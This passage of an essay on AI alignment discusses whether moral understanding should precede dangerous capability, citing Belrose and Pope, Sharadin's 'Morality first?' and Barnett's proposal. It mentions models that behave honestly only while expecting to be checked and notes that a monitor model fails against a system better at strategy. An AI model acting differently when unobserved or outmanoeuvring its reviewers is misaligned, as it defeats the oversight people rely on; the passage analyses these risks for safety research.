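Belrose and Pope could reply that these failures came from particular training choices and that developers can train systems to act on what they know. OpenAI's attempts to train models to stop when they can't proceed honestly will test this. If the training works in long tasks as well as short ones, early moral understanding will have been very valuable, because a developer can't easily reward a model for respecting an objection it doesn't understand. If the training works only while the model expects someone to check,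 Yudkowsky's distinction will look more important than whether moral understanding came before dangerous agency.

Some people want developers to make sure that moral understanding comes first. Sharadin (2024), in *Morality first?*, argues that there is no good reason to build systems that represent and respond to moral values before other kinds of value. He adds that, on one philosophical view of value, starting with morality would distort what the systems learn. He is objecting to the separation of moral values from others, such as prudence or beauty, so his argument leaves open whether developers should hold back dangerous abilities until a system acts well.

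Developers might also use the interval to study how models work inside, so that they could check directly for hidden aims. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a reply to Belrose and Pope, points out that researchers can read every number in a model but understand little of what the numbers do. It warns that as they understand more, they may learn how to make models more capable before they learn how to control them, which could shorten the safe period that the research was meant to prolong.

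Moral understanding has a modest use even if it never motivates a model. Barnett's proposal to ask a model whether an outcome is good requires it to report its judgement honestly, but not to act on that judgement when it has a task of its own. Companies can have one model review another's plans and refer doubtful ones to a person. This is useful when the reviewer can foresee a plan's consequences, but would be much less useful against a system that is better at strategy than the reviewer, because recognising a harmful outcome doesn't help if nobody can tell that the plan leads to it.
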